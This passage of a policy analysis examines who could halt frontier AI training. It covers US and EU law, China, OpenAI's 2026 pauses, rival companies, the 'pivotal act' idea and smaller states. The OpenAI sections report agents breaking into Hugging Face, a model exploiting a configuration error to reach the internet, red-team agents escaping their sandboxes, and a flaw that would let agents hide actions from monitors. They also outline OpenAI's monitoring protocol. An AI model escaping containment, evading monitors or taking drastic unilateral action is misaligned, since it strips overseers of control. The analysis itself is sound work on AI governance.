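Congress has two such proposals. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system after a serious incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in compute to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. A model still in training has earned nothing, so the bill would not cover it. If Congress extended the bill to training, a developer could still defy an emergency order and face a maximum fine of $20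 million a day. Over the last 30 days of a run, that comes to $600 million, not much more than OpenAI spent on all its final training runs in 2024, so a developer that expected to win the race might choose to pay it.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes much further and would forbid anyone to train or modify a model above 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department had hired its staff and written safety rules. Grok 4's run used about 50 times that much. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, which a company cannot treat as a business expense. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House and Senate versions both went to committee in September, and that a current executive order rules out mandatory licensing before release. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented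 threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders plans to revive the bill in January 2027.

### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission power over companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand that a company reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's sale or withdraw it. It can also fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An American developer could lose a large market this way, but if it accepts the loss and trains in Texas, the Commission cannot switch off the machines. Member states could use their own police and emergency powers against a data centre on their soil, but few of the largest projects are in the EU.

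China has no general AI law. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require security reviews for many public services and let regulators suspend services that break the rules, but they exempt research that a company does not offer to the public. This leaves the same legal gap as in the United States, but the Chinese government has many other ways to put pressure on a company, and courts rarely block it. In November 2020, regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's share offering two days before trading was due to start. A similar instruction to an AI developer would probably work just as quickly. However, the government might not want to stop the project, because it hopes to catch up with the United States.

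### When OpenAI stopped its own training

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are the best available evidence of what a halt involves when the operator cooperates. The first was a response to its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Engineers then reviewed each job to decide which could safely resume.

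The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August, and some smaller experiments were still waiting on 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Other research continued throughout. A government that ordered a company to "stop training" would therefore have to say which training jobs it meant, and it would need a full list of them to check that the company had obeyed.

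An operator can stop a single job far faster than any attacker could. OpenAI's new monitoring system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If they cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to pause the job. The system uses about a fifth as much compute as the work it monitors.

The second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its research network. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying these agents escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

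Even a willing operator may not see everything its systems do. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not checked this.

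No government ordered either pause, and OpenAI decided when each should end. When it delayed its Astra model in August, it informed the White House voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In February, Anthropic had weakened its promise to pause. A company that stops alone falls behind its competitors, so voluntary pauses will probably stay short unless those competitors stop too.

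### A company against its rival

A company that thinks a competitor's project is dangerous has no police or army. It has four main lawful options, and only one works without anyone else's help.

| Option | Whose help it needs | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| publish evidence of the danger | officials, investors or the rival's staff | nothing by itself |
| sue the rival | a court | conduct that breaks a law the company can enforce |
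| refuse to supply its own chips or cloud service | nobody's | work that depends on those machines |
| ask a government to act | the government's | whatever that government may lawfully order |

Evidence can have a large effect if it reaches a government willing to act. Amazon's findings about Fable 5 led to a government order, and within hours of the order's arrival every customer had lost access to two of Anthropic's models. But the researchers had tested a model that Amazon could use. A competitor can rarely test an unreleased model, so it would have to rely on rumours or on someone inside the rival company.

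Lawsuits are slow, and a judge will want proof of a specific legal wrong. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, asked an American court to block OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company while his case was pending. The judge refused in March 2025. That dispute was about OpenAI's founding promises, and the court had documents to examine. It would be much harder to prove that a half-trained model is likely to cause a catastrophe.

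Refusing service works only if the rival depends on the company. SpaceX could decline to renew its rental contracts with Anthropic and Google, but both customers have other data centres, so this would do little more than delay them. Nvidia could do far more harm to a developer that uses only its chips. If several suppliers agreed to refuse the same customer, they would no longer be acting alone, and American antitrust law might treat the agreement as an illegal boycott.

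Breaking into a rival's systems is a crime in most countries. About 80 countries have joined the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which requires them to outlaw unauthorised access and damage to data and makes no exception for a company that fears its competitor's model. The attacking company's staff could go to prison, and its own government would have good reason to shut down the company's project.

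### The pivotal act

A company with a far more powerful AI than anyone else's might be able to stop a rival without the help of courts or suppliers. Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term "pivotal act" for a step drastic enough to keep everyone else from building a dangerous AI. The first developer of a powerful and controllable system would use it to take that step.

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that one careful developer achieves little by holding back, because chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods. He expects that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He concludes that somebody has to stop them, and he thinks a weak, obviously safe AI could not. To indicate roughly how much power the task requires, he gives the example of an AI that destroys all the world's graphics processors, the chips developers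 use for training. He did not offer this as a plan.

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that merely intending such an act does harm. If other developers and governments learn that a laboratory plans to disable their computers, they have reason to fear it, race against it and refuse to cooperate on safety. Critch would rather have developers show the public how dangerous AI can be, so that many institutions can agree on limits and enforce them.

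Critch's objection is stronger now that strategists openly discuss sabotage, because a laboratory preparing a pivotal act would be making the kind of bid for dominance that MAIM's advocates expect other states to attack. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest if governments will not act in time, but in his TIME article a year later he asked governments to do the enforcing.

The idea also makes a heavy demand on alignment, which means getting an AI to do what its developers intend. The AI need not share every human value, but it has to carry out one enormously destructive task correctly the first time, and then stop. Yudkowsky himself doubts that anyone is on course to manage this. Suppose the act ends the danger if the AI obeys and causes a catastrophe if it does not. Acting is then safer than waiting only if

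chance that the AI disobeys < chance that others cause a catastrophe if nobody stops them

Someone who puts the second probability at 90 per cent would use an AI that was only 20 per cent likely to obey, while someone who puts it at 10 per cent would want one that was more than 90 per cent likely to. The comparison leaves out any war the act might start and the chance that governments would have solved the problem peacefully. It also assumes that the developer would give up its power afterwards, although an AI that can disable everyone's computers could also let its owner rule everyone else.

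### Smaller states

Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have nuclear weapons but much smaller AI industries than the United States or China. Their weapons make it dangerous to invade them, so they might risk covert sabotage that a small country without nuclear weapons would not. North Korea also has skilled hackers and little trade to lose. A threat to use the weapons would be hard to believe, because the United States or China could destroy any of these countries in return. Britain's submarine missiles also come from a stock it shares with the United States, so it is badly placed to threaten American data centres.

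States that control an essential supply can do more without using force. Taiwan could stop TSMC from shipping chips to American companies, South Korea could withhold memory, and the Netherlands could stop ASML from selling or servicing its machines. Like bombing chip factories, cutting off supplies would not delay a project that already had all its chips, so a supplier would have to act long before the project was close to finishing. It would also be acting against a country that helps protect it, since all three rely on American military support, and Taiwan would probably be risking its independence.

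Countries that host foreign data centres can act more quickly because they have legal authority over them. Malaysia could order the operators of the large sites in Johor to disconnect their Chinese customers, and so interrupt Chinese training more directly than most nuclear powers could. But the customers might still have checkpoints elsewhere from which to resume training, and Malaysia would lose the investment.

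A state with neither weapons nor control of a supply bottleneck has little leverage over a developer. It can protect whistleblowers, publish what it learns and ban a model from its own market, but a developer could easily do without most such markets. Many of these states would probably have to accept whatever the leading powers built.

Recent proposals for middle powers, meaning countries with some influence but no chance of winning the race, are meant to improve on that. Forethought, a research organisation, expects American companies to build superintelligence and imagines the United States then producing 99 per cent of the world's economic output. It advises Britain, the rest of Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to exploit America's need for their help against China. This could give them influence over what happens after the race, but it would also help the United States win it. Other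 analysts call this reliance on a superpower a "vassal's wager", because the weaker country can only hope that its ally will respect its independence once the ally no longer needs help.

Those analysts propose that middle powers jointly deter anyone from building superintelligence, even if the superpowers refuse to cooperate at first. Another plan would extend MAIM by creating an international organisation to hold most of the world's advanced compute in a few secure facilities. Both plans depend on many countries acting together. If the Netherlands alone stopped selling chipmaking machines, American companies could keep using the ones they had, and Washington could punish one small ally. Punishing the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan at once would be much harder, because together they supply most of the machines, memory and chips that American developers need. But those four would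 first have to negotiate what would amount to a treaty, agreeing on what to forbid, how to check it and who would bear the losses.
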